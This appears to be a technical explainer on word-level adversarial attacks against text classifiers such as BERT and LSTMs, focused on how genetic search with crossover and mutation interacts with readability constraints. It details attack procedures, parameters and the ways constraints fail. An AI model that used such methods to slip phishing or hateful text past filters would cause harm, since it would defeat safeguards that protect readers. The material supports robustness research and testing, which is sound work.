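# Keeping Adversarial Text Readable: Crossover, Mutation and Their Constraints in Word-Level Attacks

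## What a word-level attack is and what counts as readable

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as favorable or unfavorable for film reviews and spam or not spam for emails. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a small change to the input can make them choose the wrong category. An input designed to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example. The procedure for producing it is an attack, and its target is the victim model. A word-level attack replaces a few words of an existing text and leaves the rest unchanged.

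*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labeled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" leaves the compliment the same to a human reader, but the classifier then labeled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

Attackers can also misspell words or rewrite whole sentences, but *RTD-Guard* (2026), a proposal for detecting adversarial text, treats word-level attacks as the main practical threat. Spell-checkers often catch typos, and sentence rewrites succeed less often and change the meaning more.

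The idea of an adversarial example came from image recognition, where an attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. It fits text badly because an attacker can only keep a word or replace it with a different one. As *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) puts it, in text "all changes are perceptible". Attacks on text therefore need a standard other than invisibility. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks that barely alter a text's appearance, such as a character swap that readers skim over, from attacks that barely alter its meaning, such as a synonym swap. Word-level attacks mostly rely on meaning, so the reader sees the new word but should have no reason to object to it. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) concludes that a robustness test for text has to check meaning, fluency and the validity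 of the edits, along with the label.

### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, the software that Morris and colleagues' paper introduced, rebuilds 16 published attacks from interchangeable pieces of four kinds.

The *goal function* is a test on the victim's output. For a classifier, the goal is usually any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The *transformation* generates new texts, for instance by replacing a word with a thesaurus entry or with a neighbor in a set of word vectors, lists of numbers that place words of similar use close together. The *constraints* are yes-or-no tests that an altered text must pass to count as valid. One might require a new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, and another might require the whole sentence to stay similar enough to the original. The *search method* determines which possible edits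 to try and in what order. In the example above, the goal was any label but "positive", the transformation replaced "perfect" with its neighbor "spotless", and the new text passed the constraints.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) defines the search space formally. Let x be the original text and C₁ to Cₘ the constraints. The search space S(x) is the set of all texts x′ that the transformation can produce from x and for which C₁(x, x′), …, Cₘ(x, x′) all hold. The attack succeeds if the search finds some x′ in S(x) that meets the goal. Readability rules usually enter as constraints, which shrink S(x). Success rates are hard to compare when constraints differ, because looser constraints leave more candidates, which makes it more likely that one of them fools the victim model even if the search is no better.

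How many candidates are there? Take a text of W words, each with T possible substitutes. Every word then has T + 1 options, since it can also stay as it is. The choices are independent, so they multiply to (T + 1)^W combinations. One of these is the untouched original, which leaves

(T + 1)^W − 1

altered texts. Alzantot and colleagues started from eight neighbors per word. With T = 8, a ten-word sentence has 9^10 − 1 = 3,486,784,400 altered versions. At a thousand queries a second, running all of them past the victim would take about 40 days. For twenty words, a typical length for a sentence in the film-review data that many of these studies use, the count is about 1.2 × 10^19.

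Constraints reduce this number. The attacks in TextAttack all leave stop words such as "the" and "to" unchanged, so if four of the ten words are stop words, 9^6 − 1 = 531,440 versions remain. That is still too many to try for every sentence in a test set, so attackers use search methods that try only some of them.

### The vocabulary of genetic search

Genetic algorithms are a family of search methods modeled on breeding. They keep many altered versions of the text at once, called the *population*, and replace it each round with a new *generation*. *Fitness* is a number that ranks the candidates, normally by how close each one brings the victim model to the desired error. *Selection* picks parents for the next generation at random, favoring fitter candidates. *Crossover*, or recombination, combines parts of two parents into a new candidate, the child. *Mutation* makes a fresh edit to a single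 candidate, which introduces words that neither parent had.

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, illustrate their attack with the sentence "green grapes are very tasty". They store each candidate as a list of changes, each pairing a position with a new word. The list (2, apples), (4, highly) stands for "green apples are highly tasty". Suppose a second candidate holds (4, extremely) and (5, delicious). Crossover copies each replacement into the child with probability one half, and if both parents have changed the same word, it picks either replacement with equal probability. One possible child is "green apples are extremely tasty". Mutation might then change "green" to "fresh".

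Fitness in this scheme is the gap between the victim's score for the correct class and its score for the wrong one, and smaller gaps are better. It does not measure readability or meaning, so swapping grapes for apples carries no penalty even though it changes which fruit the sentence is about. To keep the text readable, the designer has to rely on the choice of substitutes, constraints, or an extra term in the fitness score.

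### Four things that "readable" can mean

People who complain that an attack produces bad text may mean different faults. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) separates four requirements. *Semantics* requires the altered text to keep the original's meaning, *grammaticality* limits its grammatical errors, *overlap* keeps it close to the original character by character, and *non-suspicion* requires it to look unaltered. The paper illustrates each with a damaged version of the opening of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The middle column below adds the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the original into each version.

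| Altered line | Character edits | Requirement it illustrates breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | 4 | Semantics |
| Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | 1 | Grammaticality |
| Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | 9 | Overlap |
| Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | 10 | Non-suspicion |

The winter line is good English and would not seem odd to a reader who didn't know the poem, but it names the wrong season. Adding one letter to make "compares" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar. The "gonna" line asks the same question in acceptable grammar, but its vocabulary reveals the change, since Shakespeare never used the word, which was first recorded in 1806.

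The character counts show that one test can be a poor substitute for another. A limit of five edits would accept the winter line, which has lost the meaning, and reject the "gonna" line, which has kept it. The "gonna" line is also one edit further from the original than the scrambled line that illustrates poor overlap.

Real attacks produce the same faults. Morris and colleagues collected examples from TextFooler, a widely used synonym-substitution attack, run against BERT on film reviews. A "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which is grammatical but has a different meaning. "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical. "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical and lets readers roughly work out the original meaning, but hardly anyone would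 write it.

Attackers want to preserve meaning mainly because the correct label should then stay the same. But either can change without the other. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Singh and colleagues show the opposite case with a news story about a bill that the US Senate passed on a Wednesday. A2T, an earlier attack that they ran for comparison, changed the day to Thursday, which made the report false but left its topic label correct.

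*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) uses a coarser division that depends on this point. It calls a text *valid* if people perceive the same relevant property in it as in the original, which for a classification task means the same label. It calls a text *natural* if people think a human wrote it. A text can therefore be valid without keeping the original meaning, and the Thursday story would qualify. For an attack on sentiment classifiers, a high validity score means only that readers can still tell praise from complaint.

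Non-suspicion is the least stable of the four, because it depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence may look normal in a kindergartner's homework and odd in an academic paper. Suspicion is also a matter of degree. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) compare two altered versions of a review that began "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One attack turned "graced" into "gaced", which could pass for a human typo. TextFooler produced "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which is much harder to explain as a human error.

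### The measures

Studies of these attacks report a handful of automatic measures.

The *perturbation rate* is the share of words that differ from the original. It equals 100 · H(x, x′) / |x| percent, where H(x, x′) is the number of positions at which the original x and the altered text x′ have different words, and |x| is the number of words in the original. The winter line changes one word in eight, or 12.5%. The formula assumes texts of equal length, which substitution guarantees but insertion and deletion do not.

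*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the count of character edits in the table above. It suits attacks that misspell words but is less informative for synonym swaps, since a good synonym may share no letters with the word it replaces.

A *sentence-similarity score* is meant to measure how close two texts are in meaning. A sentence encoder, a neural network trained for the purpose, turns each text into a vector. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 when they point the same way. Many studies use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. To use the score as a constraint, the attacker sets a minimum and discards every candidate below it.

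*Perplexity* is a rough gauge of fluency. A language model assigns each word in the text a probability given the words before it. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ). If the model gave every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Odd wording raises perplexity. Because some original texts are already unusual, Yoo and colleagues report the percentage change in perplexity from the original to the altered text, using the language model GPT-2.

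Singh and colleagues tested their genetic attack on film reviews, with a small convolutional network as the victim. The attack cut the model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, changed 21.4% of the words and had a mean similarity score of 0.83. BAE, an attack that takes its substitutes from BERT, left accuracy at 27.6%, changed 12.9% of the words and scored 0.85. The genetic attack changed about two-thirds more words than BAE, but its similarity score was only 0.02 lower. A score in the 0.8s is weak evidence that a text has kept its meaning, and small differences between attacks on this measure deserve little weight.

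None of these numbers measures suspicion directly. Tonni and colleagues observe that earlier work had largely failed to measure non-suspicion automatically, and researchers generally have to ask people whether a text looks suspicious.

### When a reader matters

How readable an adversarial text must be depends on who will read it and whether that reader is on the attacker's side. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attacks by what the attacker may change. Their categories range from attacks where the altered input must be indistinguishable from a given original to attacks where any input will do. In between, the attacker may have to preserve some content or merely avoid looking suspicious. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would strictly need indistinguishability and found no compelling case.

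Some attacks must preserve meaning but don't need to hide that the content was altered. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to get past a copyright detector. The viewers can see the cropping and don't mind. Morris and colleagues give a textual counterpart, an illegally shared PDF whose readers know it has been altered and only want the content. Tonni and colleagues cite a similar argument by Chen and colleagues that an offensive message altered to get past a web filter must still convey the insult but need not look unaltered.

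Some adversarial text has to work on human readers as well as on a classifier. A phishing email has to get past the spam filter and then convince its recipient, who may well have learned to look for clumsy language. A fake review has to read as if a customer wrote it. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fooling only the machine achieves little in such cases, because hate speech that nobody perceives as hateful, or a phishing email in awkward English, has a negligible effect on people. The attacker therefore needs text that keeps its meaning, is grammatical and doesn't look altered. Closeness to the original wording matters much less, because the recipient never sees the original.

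Sometimes no one needs to read the adversarial text, as when developers attack their own models to find weaknesses. Singh and colleagues suggest that in fields such as finance, law and medicine, a tester may prefer the strongest attack even if its texts are unrealistic. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) accepts invalid words and broken syntax only when the purpose is to make the attacked model more robust. Even then, the edits must not change the text's correct label. If a substitution turns a favorable review into an unfavorable one, a classifier that changes its prediction is correct, and training on that text under its old label teaches the model an error.

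## The genetic attack that edits and mixes sentences

Most later genetic attacks on text build on the one that Alzantot and colleagues published at EMNLP in 2018. Their attacker can send texts to the victim model and see the labels and confidence scores it returns, but doesn't know the model's architecture, parameters or training data. The attack is targeted, and for a film review with two possible labels, the target is the opposite sentiment.

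The attack consists of a routine called Perturb, which edits one word, and a loop that mixes candidates and calls Perturb on the results.

### Editing one word

Perturb takes the original text or an altered version and replaces one word. It picks the word at random, excluding common articles and prepositions such as "a" and "to". Each remaining word's chance of being picked is proportional to its number of neighbors within a set distance among the word vectors, which favors words with more possible replacements. If word i has nᵢ such neighbors, its chance is nᵢ / Σ nⱼ, so a word with eight neighbors is four times as likely to be picked as a word with two.

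The vectors start as GloVe, a standard set learned from which words occur together in text. In this kind of set, "good" and "bad" often have nearby vectors because people use them in similar sentences, so Alzantot and colleagues adjusted the vectors by counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. Perturb takes the N = 8 nearest neighbors of the chosen word by Euclidean (straight-line) distance and discards any farther away than δ = 0.5.

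Next, a language model that Google trained on a billion words of text scores how well each remaining neighbor fits the surrounding words. Perturb keeps the K = 4 with the highest scores. There is no minimum score, so four of eight neighbors pass even if all eight read badly. If a word has four or fewer neighbors, this step removes none of them.

Finally, Perturb substitutes each remaining candidate word into the text, queries the victim model and keeps the version with the highest score for the target label. This step ignores how well the candidates fit the context, so the fourth-best fit can be chosen if it gives the highest score.

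### Mixing candidates

The attack begins by calling Perturb on the original S = 60 times, which gives a population of 60 candidates with one edit each. A candidate's fitness is the probability that the victim assigns to the target label. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The attack scores every candidate. If the victim gives the fittest one the target label, the attack returns that text and stops.
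2. Otherwise, it copies the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation, so the best score never falls.
3. It fills the other 59 places with children. For each child it draws two parents, with probabilities proportional to their fitness, and at every position it takes the word from one parent or the other with equal probability.
4. It calls Perturb once on each child.

The attack stops after G = 20 generations if it has not succeeded. Creating the first population takes up to 60 × 4 = 240 queries to the victim, since Perturb tries up to four words each time. A full round uses 60 queries for scoring and up to 59 × 4 = 236 for editing. The maximum is therefore 240 + 20 × 296 = 6,160 queries, far fewer than the billions of possible versions of even a ten-word sentence.

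### One generation by hand

Suppose an attacker wants a victim to label this review positive: "The story is silly and the acting is terrible, so I left before the end." The example uses invented neighbors and scores, and a population of four instead of 60. Only four words have neighbors within 0.5: "silly" has eight, "terrible" six, "story" four and "acting" two. The total is 20, so Perturb picks "silly" with probability 8/20, or 40%.

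Suppose it does. The neighbors are "daft", "foolish", "inane", "dumb", "ridiculous", "absurd", "stupid" and "goofy", and the language model ranks the last four highest in this sentence. The victim model gave the original a positive score of 0.10. The score is 0.12 with "ridiculous", 0.16 with "absurd", 0.07 with "stupid" and 0.24 with "goofy", so Perturb inserts "goofy". Three more calls to Perturb on the original sentence complete the population.

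| Candidate | Edit | Score for "positive" | Chance per draw of becoming a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | silly → goofy | 0.24 | 30% |
| B | story → narrative | 0.16 | 20% |
| C | terrible → horrific | 0.28 | 35% |
| D | acting → performance | 0.12 | 15% |

The scores add up to 0.80, and each candidate's chance is its score divided by that total. No score is above 0.5, so the victim still labels all four texts negative. C goes into the next generation unchanged, and three children fill the remaining places.

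Suppose the attack draws A and C as the first pair of parents. They differ at two positions, so four children are equally likely. One has both edits, two have one edit each, and one is the original sentence. A child always has a changed word where both parents do, and half the time where only one does, so if the parents have a and b changed words, the child has (a + b)/2 on average. Perturb then usually changes one more word, so the average number of changes tends to grow by about one per generation, before accounting for selection.

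A child that inherits both edits reads, "The story is goofy and the acting is horrific, so I left before the end." The attack does not test this combination. The language model ranked "goofy" while the acting was still "terrible", and "horrific" while the story was still "silly". The two edits happen to fit together here, but the attack would have kept the child even if they had not.

Perturb now edits the child. Suppose it picks "story", whose four neighbors all pass the language model check. "Narrative" gives the highest positive score, 0.52, and the text becomes "The narrative is goofy and the acting is horrific, so I left before the end." At the start of the next round, the victim labels this text positive, and the attack returns it. Three of its 15 words differ from the original.

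### Where the attack checks the text

A constraint compares a candidate with either the original text or the latest altered version. As Alzantot and colleagues describe it, the attack uses the altered version for two of its readability tests and the original for one.

| Step | Readability test | Reference text |
|---|---|---|
| Finding neighbors | The new word lies within 0.5 of the word it replaces | Latest version |
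| Ranking by the language model | The new word is among the four that best fit the surrounding words | Latest version |
| Choosing by the victim's score | None | None |
| Copying the fittest candidate | None | None |
| Crossover | None | None |
| Limiting the number of changes | At most 20% of words differ in a review, or 25% in the entailment task described below | Original |

The choice of reference text makes no difference while the attack builds its first population, because the latest version is still the original, but it matters from the first children onward. If Perturb had picked "goofy" in the example, it would have looked up the neighbors of "goofy" and could have inserted a word such as "wacky", even if that word was more than 0.5 from "silly". After several such replacements, the word can be far in meaning from the original. The limit on changes would not prevent this, because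 it counts each edited position as one change, however many times the attack has edited it.

The attack has no separate check for crossover, although two edits that are each acceptable can clash in the same sentence. The edit that follows does not guard against this, because the language model compares only the possible replacements for one newly picked word, and the rest of the child sentence stays the same.

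### What the attack achieved in 2018

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a then-common type of neural network that reads text word by word. It classified 90% of test film reviews correctly. The attack fooled it on 97% of 1,000 reviews that it had classified correctly, changing an average of 14.7% of the words. A greedy baseline that used Perturb without a population or crossover succeeded on 52% of reviews and changed 19% of the words.

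The greedy and genetic attacks edit words with the same routine, so the gap between their results comes from the search. Within the search, the gap could come from crossover or from the much larger number of attempts the genetic attack makes. A greedy run of 20 edits needs at most 80 queries for its replacements, while the genetic attack can need as many as 6,160. The experiments did not include a genetic search without crossover, which would have separated the two explanations.

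The second task was textual entailment, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the hypothesis and had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse. Against a simple network with 83% accuracy, the attack succeeded on 70% of 500 examples and changed 23% of the words, or about two words in an average hypothesis of nine. The attacker had many more words to work with in the reviews, since the researchers used up to 100 words of each, and 14.7% of 100 is about 15. The greedy baseline never succeeded on entailment within the limit on changes.

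A successful attack took an average of 43.5 seconds for a review and five seconds for a hypothesis on a single graphics processor. The researchers tried to defend the sentiment model by adding 1,000 adversarial reviews to its training data and retraining it from scratch. The retrained model classified nearly all of those reviews correctly but was no more robust on the test set.

The published examples vary in quality. In a review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", the attack replaced the three adjectives with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", which preserves the complaint. In the same review, it changed "considered" to "regarded" in "the one part I considered slightly funny", which is ungrammatical because "regarded" needs "as". In an entailment example, it changed "holding up signs of protest" to "holding up signals of protest". "Signal"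 is a synonym of "sign" in some contexts, but not when the sign is a placard. The distance test cannot detect this error because each word has a single vector covering all its senses. Volunteers in a user study still recognized the original sentiment of most altered reviews.

These figures come from attacks on two small networks from 2018 that were built on fixed word vectors, so the success rates are a poor guide to how well the attack would work against a current language model.

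### The paper and the programs

The published description does not specify whether Perturb may pick a word that it has already changed. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues assumed that the attack could substitute the same word several times, and they warned that this leads to semantic drift, the gradual loss of the original meaning. Their account of the attack is partly inexact, since they describe the language-model test as a limit on how far an edit may lower the text's probability, whereas Alzantot's team described a ranking. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), presents repeated changes to one word as a modification that Wang introduced later, which would mean that the original attack did not make them.

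Two software packages that rebuild the attack support the survey's account. The search code in TextAttack's *Reimplementation of search method from Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* cites the Alzantot team's released program as its source. The code stores a weight for each word of each candidate and sets that weight to zero after editing the word, so it cannot pick the word again. Crossover copies the weight along with the word, which keeps the record of edited words correct when two texts mix. TextAttack adds a separate constraint against modifying any word twice.

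OpenAttack, which links to the same released program, achieves a similar result differently. Before the search starts, it lists the neighbors of every word in the original. If it picks a word that has already been changed, it draws again. It drops this rule only when no unchanged word with neighbors is left, and even then it takes the replacement from the original word's list, so repeated edits cannot move a word beyond its first set of neighbors. Since both packages link to the released program and avoid changed words, the program probably avoids them too, even though the paper omits the rule.

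The rule also changes what the distance test measures. As in the paper, TextAttack compares a new word with the one it replaces in the latest version. Under the rule, the replaced word is always the original, so the test also measures the distance from the original. The language model's ranking still depends on the surrounding words, some of which may have changed.

The versions differ in other ways that affect how strong the attack is and how readable its texts are.

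| | Alzantot and colleagues | TextAttack | OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and generations | 60 and 20 | 60 and 20 | 20 and 20 by default |
| Words never edited | Common articles and prepositions | Stop words | A default list of filtered words |
| Language model | Keeps the best four | Keeps the best four | None |
| Edit that fails to raise the score | No rule given | Rejects it and tries another word | Rejects it |
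| Child after crossover | No check | No check | No check |
| Limit on changed words | 20% for reviews, 25% for entailment | 20% | None |
| Goal | One chosen label | Any wrong label | Either |

TextAttack can check crossover more strictly than the paper does. Its general search code can test each child against the constraints, repeat the crossover up to 20 times if the child fails, and use one of the parents if every attempt fails. The ready-made version of the Alzantot attack turns this check off, which matches the original design.

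For entailment, TextAttack counts turning "entailment" into "neutral" as a success, but the 2018 experiments required "contradiction". OpenAttack's version has fewer readability rules but also a smaller default population. A success rate from either package is therefore not a replication of the 97% or the 70%, even when a study calls the method Alzantot's.

The genetic attack can still succeed when repeated edits are banned. Jia and colleagues used the original text to fix the allowed substitutes for each word, barred repeated substitutions and ran the search with 60 candidates for 40 rounds. The attack reduced the accuracy of three normally trained film-review models to between 6.9% and 9.6%.

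## Why mixing two acceptable sentences can give an unacceptable one

Suppose an attack starts from "the films seemed dull" and checks the grammar after every edit. It can change "seemed" to "are" and get "the films are dull". Or, because "seemed" goes with a singular or a plural subject, it can first change "films" to "film", then "seemed" to "is", then "dull" to "dreary", and get "the film is dreary". Every sentence on both routes is grammatical. Most attacks wouldn't allow three changes in four words, but they could make the same edits in a long review.

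Crossover builds a child by taking each word from one parent or the other. The parents share "the" and differ in the other three words, so there are 2³ = 8 equally likely children.

| Subject and verb | Children | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|
| films are | the films are dull; the films are dreary | Yes |
| film is | the film is dull; the film is dreary | Yes |
| films is | the films is dull; the films is dreary | No |
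| film are | the film are dull; the film are dreary | No |

Half the children are ungrammatical, although both parents passed every check. The noun and the verb are linked because the choice of one limits the choice of the other. Taking them from different parents can produce an ungrammatical child only if the parents differ at both positions. If both parents had "films", every child would have it too, with a verb that one of the parents already used after it.

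### Ways of mixing two texts

The example uses word-by-word crossover, the method of the 2018 genetic attack. The two words in a linked pair come from different parents half the time, however long the text is and however close together the words are. The risk of separating at least one pair grows with the number of pairs. If the parents differ on three separate linked pairs, the child keeps all three intact with probability (1/2)³, or 12.5%.

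Single-cut crossover takes the beginning of the child from one parent and the rest from the other. TextAttack uses it in an "improved genetic algorithm", which it credits to a 2019 paper by Xiaosen Wang, Hao Jin and Kun He. A comment in the code explains the choice as a closer imitation of biological crossover and doesn't mention readability. The method is nevertheless much gentler on neighboring words. A text of n words has n − 1 places to cut, and only one of them lies between two given neighbors, so the chance of separating them is 1/(n − 1). That is 1/3 for the four-word example, about 7% for a 15-word sentence and about 1% for a 100-word review. (TextAttack's code also allows a cut before the first word, which copies the whole second parent and lowers the chance to 1/n.)

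The advantage of a single cut shrinks as the linked words move apart. If the second word is d places after the first, d of the n − 1 possible cuts separate them, so the chance of separating them is d/(n − 1). In "the films that my brother rented last week are dull", the verb comes seven places after its subject, so a single cut separates them with probability 7/9, or 78%, compared with 50% for word-by-word crossover. A single cut is safer for pairs that are less than half the text apart, which includes most grammatical links in all but short texts.

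Both methods assume that the parents' words line up, so that the fifth word of one parent has the same place in the sentence as the fifth word of the other. Substitution preserves this alignment, but deletion breaks it. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generates altered versions of a question to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answer. Its algorithm can delete words as well as replace them. In the main text, crossover cuts sentences into random segments and joins them at random, while the appendix specifies a single cut.

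Even a single cut can produce ungrammatical sentences when the parents are missing words. For example, if the original is "the long film is very dull", one parent might drop "long", giving "the film is very dull", and the other might drop "very", giving "the long film is dull". Both are acceptable and have five words. A cut after the second word gives "the film film is dull" and "the long is very dull". A cut after the third gives "the film is is dull" and "the long film very dull". Only cuts after the first or fourth word avoid errors, and they just reproduce the parents. Joining free segments can also put them in the wrong order.

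Song and colleagues do not describe any test of the children, though they make texts closer in meaning to the original more likely to become parents. The odd wording in their published examples comes from word substitution rather than crossover, as when a question about a golfer who won two championships becomes one about a "driver" who won a "triple_crown". A method for measuring uncertainty can tolerate some odd wording because it pools many altered questions and weights them by similarity, but an attack usually has to produce a single text, which is all the reader sees.

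Singh and colleagues avoid misalignment by storing each candidate as a list of changes to the original. Every entry names a position in the original text, so a given position refers to the same place in both parents. If mutation picks a position already on the list, it overwrites the entry, so the list never holds two changes to one word. The researchers chose this format mainly to save memory and computation.

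However, the format does not keep linked pairs of words together. Suppose the original is "the films seemed dull", one parent is the list (3, are), and the other is the list (2, film), (3, is), (4, dreary). Both lists change the third word, so the child gets "are" or "is" with equal probability. It copies "film" half the time and otherwise keeps "films". The child therefore contains "films is" a quarter of the time and "film are" another quarter, exactly as in word-by-word crossover. Crossover can also undo the match between a new word and its context. In the method used by Singh's team, mutation looks for a replacement that suits up to four words on either side, but a later crossover can replace those neighbours.

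### Which rules still hold after crossover

Some constraints still hold whenever two valid texts are mixed. If the only rule is that each new word must come from a thesaurus entry for the original word, any mixture of two valid texts is valid, because each of its words has already passed the test in one of the parents. Only rules that check each word separately give this guarantee.

To state this exactly, let V be the set of valid texts, all n words long, and assume that V is not empty. Every child of every pair of texts in V is itself in V if and only if

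V = L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ,

where Lᵢ is a list of words allowed at position i. The multiplication signs mean that V contains every text that takes one word from each list. A rule of this form is a word-by-word rule.

The thesaurus argument proves one direction. If V has this form and both parents are in V, then both parents' words at each position i are on the list Lᵢ. The child takes its word at position i from one of the parents, so all its words are on the lists and the child is in V.

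For the other direction, suppose crossover never leads out of V. Let Lᵢ be the list of words that appear at position i in at least one valid text, and choose any word wᵢ from each Lᵢ. We must show that the text w₁ … wₙ is valid, even though its words may come from n different valid texts.

1. Start with a valid text that has w₁ in first place.
2. Cross it with a valid text that has w₂ in second place, cutting after the first word. The child begins with w₁ w₂, and by assumption it is valid.
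3. Cross that child with a valid text that has w₃ in third place, cutting after the second word. The new child begins with w₁ w₂ w₃ and is valid too.
4. Continue in this way. After n − 1 crossings, the child is w₁ w₂ … wₙ, so this text is in V.

Every combination of listed words is therefore valid, as the formula requires. The proof uses only single cuts, but word-by-word crossover can produce every child that a single cut can, so the result holds for both methods. Single cuts produce bad children less often than word-by-word crossover does, but they don't make any additional rule safe.

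Subject-verb agreement shows how mixing two acceptable sentences can give an unacceptable one. "Films are" and "film is" are both grammatical, so the list of allowed nouns contains "films" and "film", and the list of allowed verbs contains "are" and "is". These lists give four combinations, but two of them, "films is" and "film are", are ungrammatical.

| Rule | What the verdict depends on | Guaranteed for every child of valid parents? |
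|---|---|---|
| New word comes from a thesaurus entry for the original word | One position | Yes |
| New word's vector lies within a fixed distance of the original word's | One position | Yes |
| Stop words stay unchanged | One position | Yes |
| Subject and verb agree | Two positions or more | No |
| At most 20% of the words differ from the original | All positions | No |
| Sentence-similarity score is at least 0.9 | All positions | No |
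| A language model gives the text at least a set probability | All positions | No |

A "no" means only that some valid parents can have an invalid child. How often this happens depends on the texts and on how strict the threshold is. Suppose a similarity rule requires a score of at least 0.9, and two parents with edits in different places pass with 0.93 and 0.92. If the losses add up, a child with all the edits scores 0.85 and fails, while a child that inherits only some of them may pass.

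Some part-of-speech rules check each word separately by looking it up in a dictionary. Others use the altered sentence to decide, for example, whether "play" is a noun or a verb, so the result also depends on the neighboring words.

The result also requires a fixed set of valid texts. Jia and colleagues define one by listing the allowed words for each position in advance. If a constraint instead compares a candidate with its previous version, no such set exists, because the same text may pass after one series of edits and fail after another.

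### When a missing check does harm

Yoo and colleagues found that the original code for two well-known attacks, the 2018 genetic attack and a later particle swarm attack, mixed texts without checking whether the result met the constraints. How much this matters depends on the rules each attack uses.

Mixing two acceptable sentences is harmless in the particle-swarm attack. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, take substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes the meanings of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units called sememes. A word can replace the original if it has the same part of speech and one of its senses has the same sememes as one of the original's. Each position therefore has its own fixed list of substitutes, and any mixture of valid texts uses only words from these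 lists. TextAttack's ready-made version of this attack also uses word-by-word rules.

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues is more prone to producing an unacceptable child from two acceptable parents, because its limit on changed words and its language model scores both depend on more than one position in the sentence. For example, the child can exceed the limit even when both parents are within it.

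Yoo's team needed the check for both attacks that use crossover because the team had added its own rules about the whole text. They compared search methods in three search spaces, each requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 between the altered text and the original. Two of the spaces measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares the vectors BERT assigns to the words of two texts, and the third used the Universal Sentence Encoder. Without the check, the two attacks could have returned texts below 0.9 that the other methods had to reject. Their success rates would have partly reflected a larger search space.

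### What word lists cannot express

Rules that check each word separately cannot require "films" with "are" and "film" with "is". If the lists of allowed words permit both of these combinations, they also permit "films is" and "film are". Excluding the two bad combinations leaves at most one good one. A designer who uses only word-by-word rules to avoid the problem therefore has to accept some errors or give up some correct sentences.

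Zang and colleagues' method reduces each word to its dictionary form, looks up substitutes, and then inflects them to fit the sentence. If every substitute for "films" is plural, such as "movies", the verb "are" remains correct whichever one the attack chooses. This rules out some correct sentences, such as "the film is dreary", but the loss is small because the attack can still produce sentences with much the same meaning.

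Matching the word forms does not account for other dependencies between words. Suppose the lists of substitutes for both adjectives in "dull and boring" include "dreary". One parent may read "dreary and boring" and the other "dull and dreary". Their child can then read "dreary and dreary", which is grammatical and follows both lists, but hardly anyone would write it. To prevent this with lists alone, the designer would have to remove "dreary" from one of them.

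Loose lists also let errors through without crossover. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, attacked the explanations that a program called LIME gives for a classifier's decisions. They looked for small edits that change which words LIME presents as important without changing the classifier's decision. They chose substitutes with TextFooler's method, which has a part-of-speech rule. A greedy search, which never mixes texts, turned "they don't seem to help much" into "they don't appears to aiding much". "Seem" and "appears" are both verbs, but only "seem" can follow "don't". A stricter list for that position could have excluded "appears", because "don't" was in the original and did not change.

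The guarantee for mixed texts also depends on the quality of the lists. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) describes a particle-swarm attack in which each position's list contains the original word and all words that chains of association connect to it. Mixing never introduces a word from outside these lists, but a reader may be unable to trace a long chain back to the original word. The attack's scoring therefore favors short chains, which discourages obscure substitutes without forbidding them.

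### Testing the child and falling back on a parent

Attacks that enforce constraints on the whole text usually test the text that crossover produces. Yoo's team added such a test to the genetic attack, and it is implemented in TextAttack's *Genetic Algorithm Word Swap*. This is the optional check mentioned earlier, which allows up to 20 retries. Each retry mixes the same two parents with new random choices. If all 21 attempts fail, one of the parents, chosen with equal probability, replaces the child.

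The attack then mutates the result as usual. Failed attempts use no queries to the victim model, because the code scores a child only after it has passed the constraints, and a parent already has a score. They still take computing time, since each may require another run of a sentence encoder. For a constraint that compares a text with its previous version, TextAttack uses one of the parents as the reference text.

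The procedure falls back on a parent when all 21 attempts fail. For a given pair of parents, the attempts are independent and each passes with probability q, so all 21 fail with probability (1 − q)²¹.

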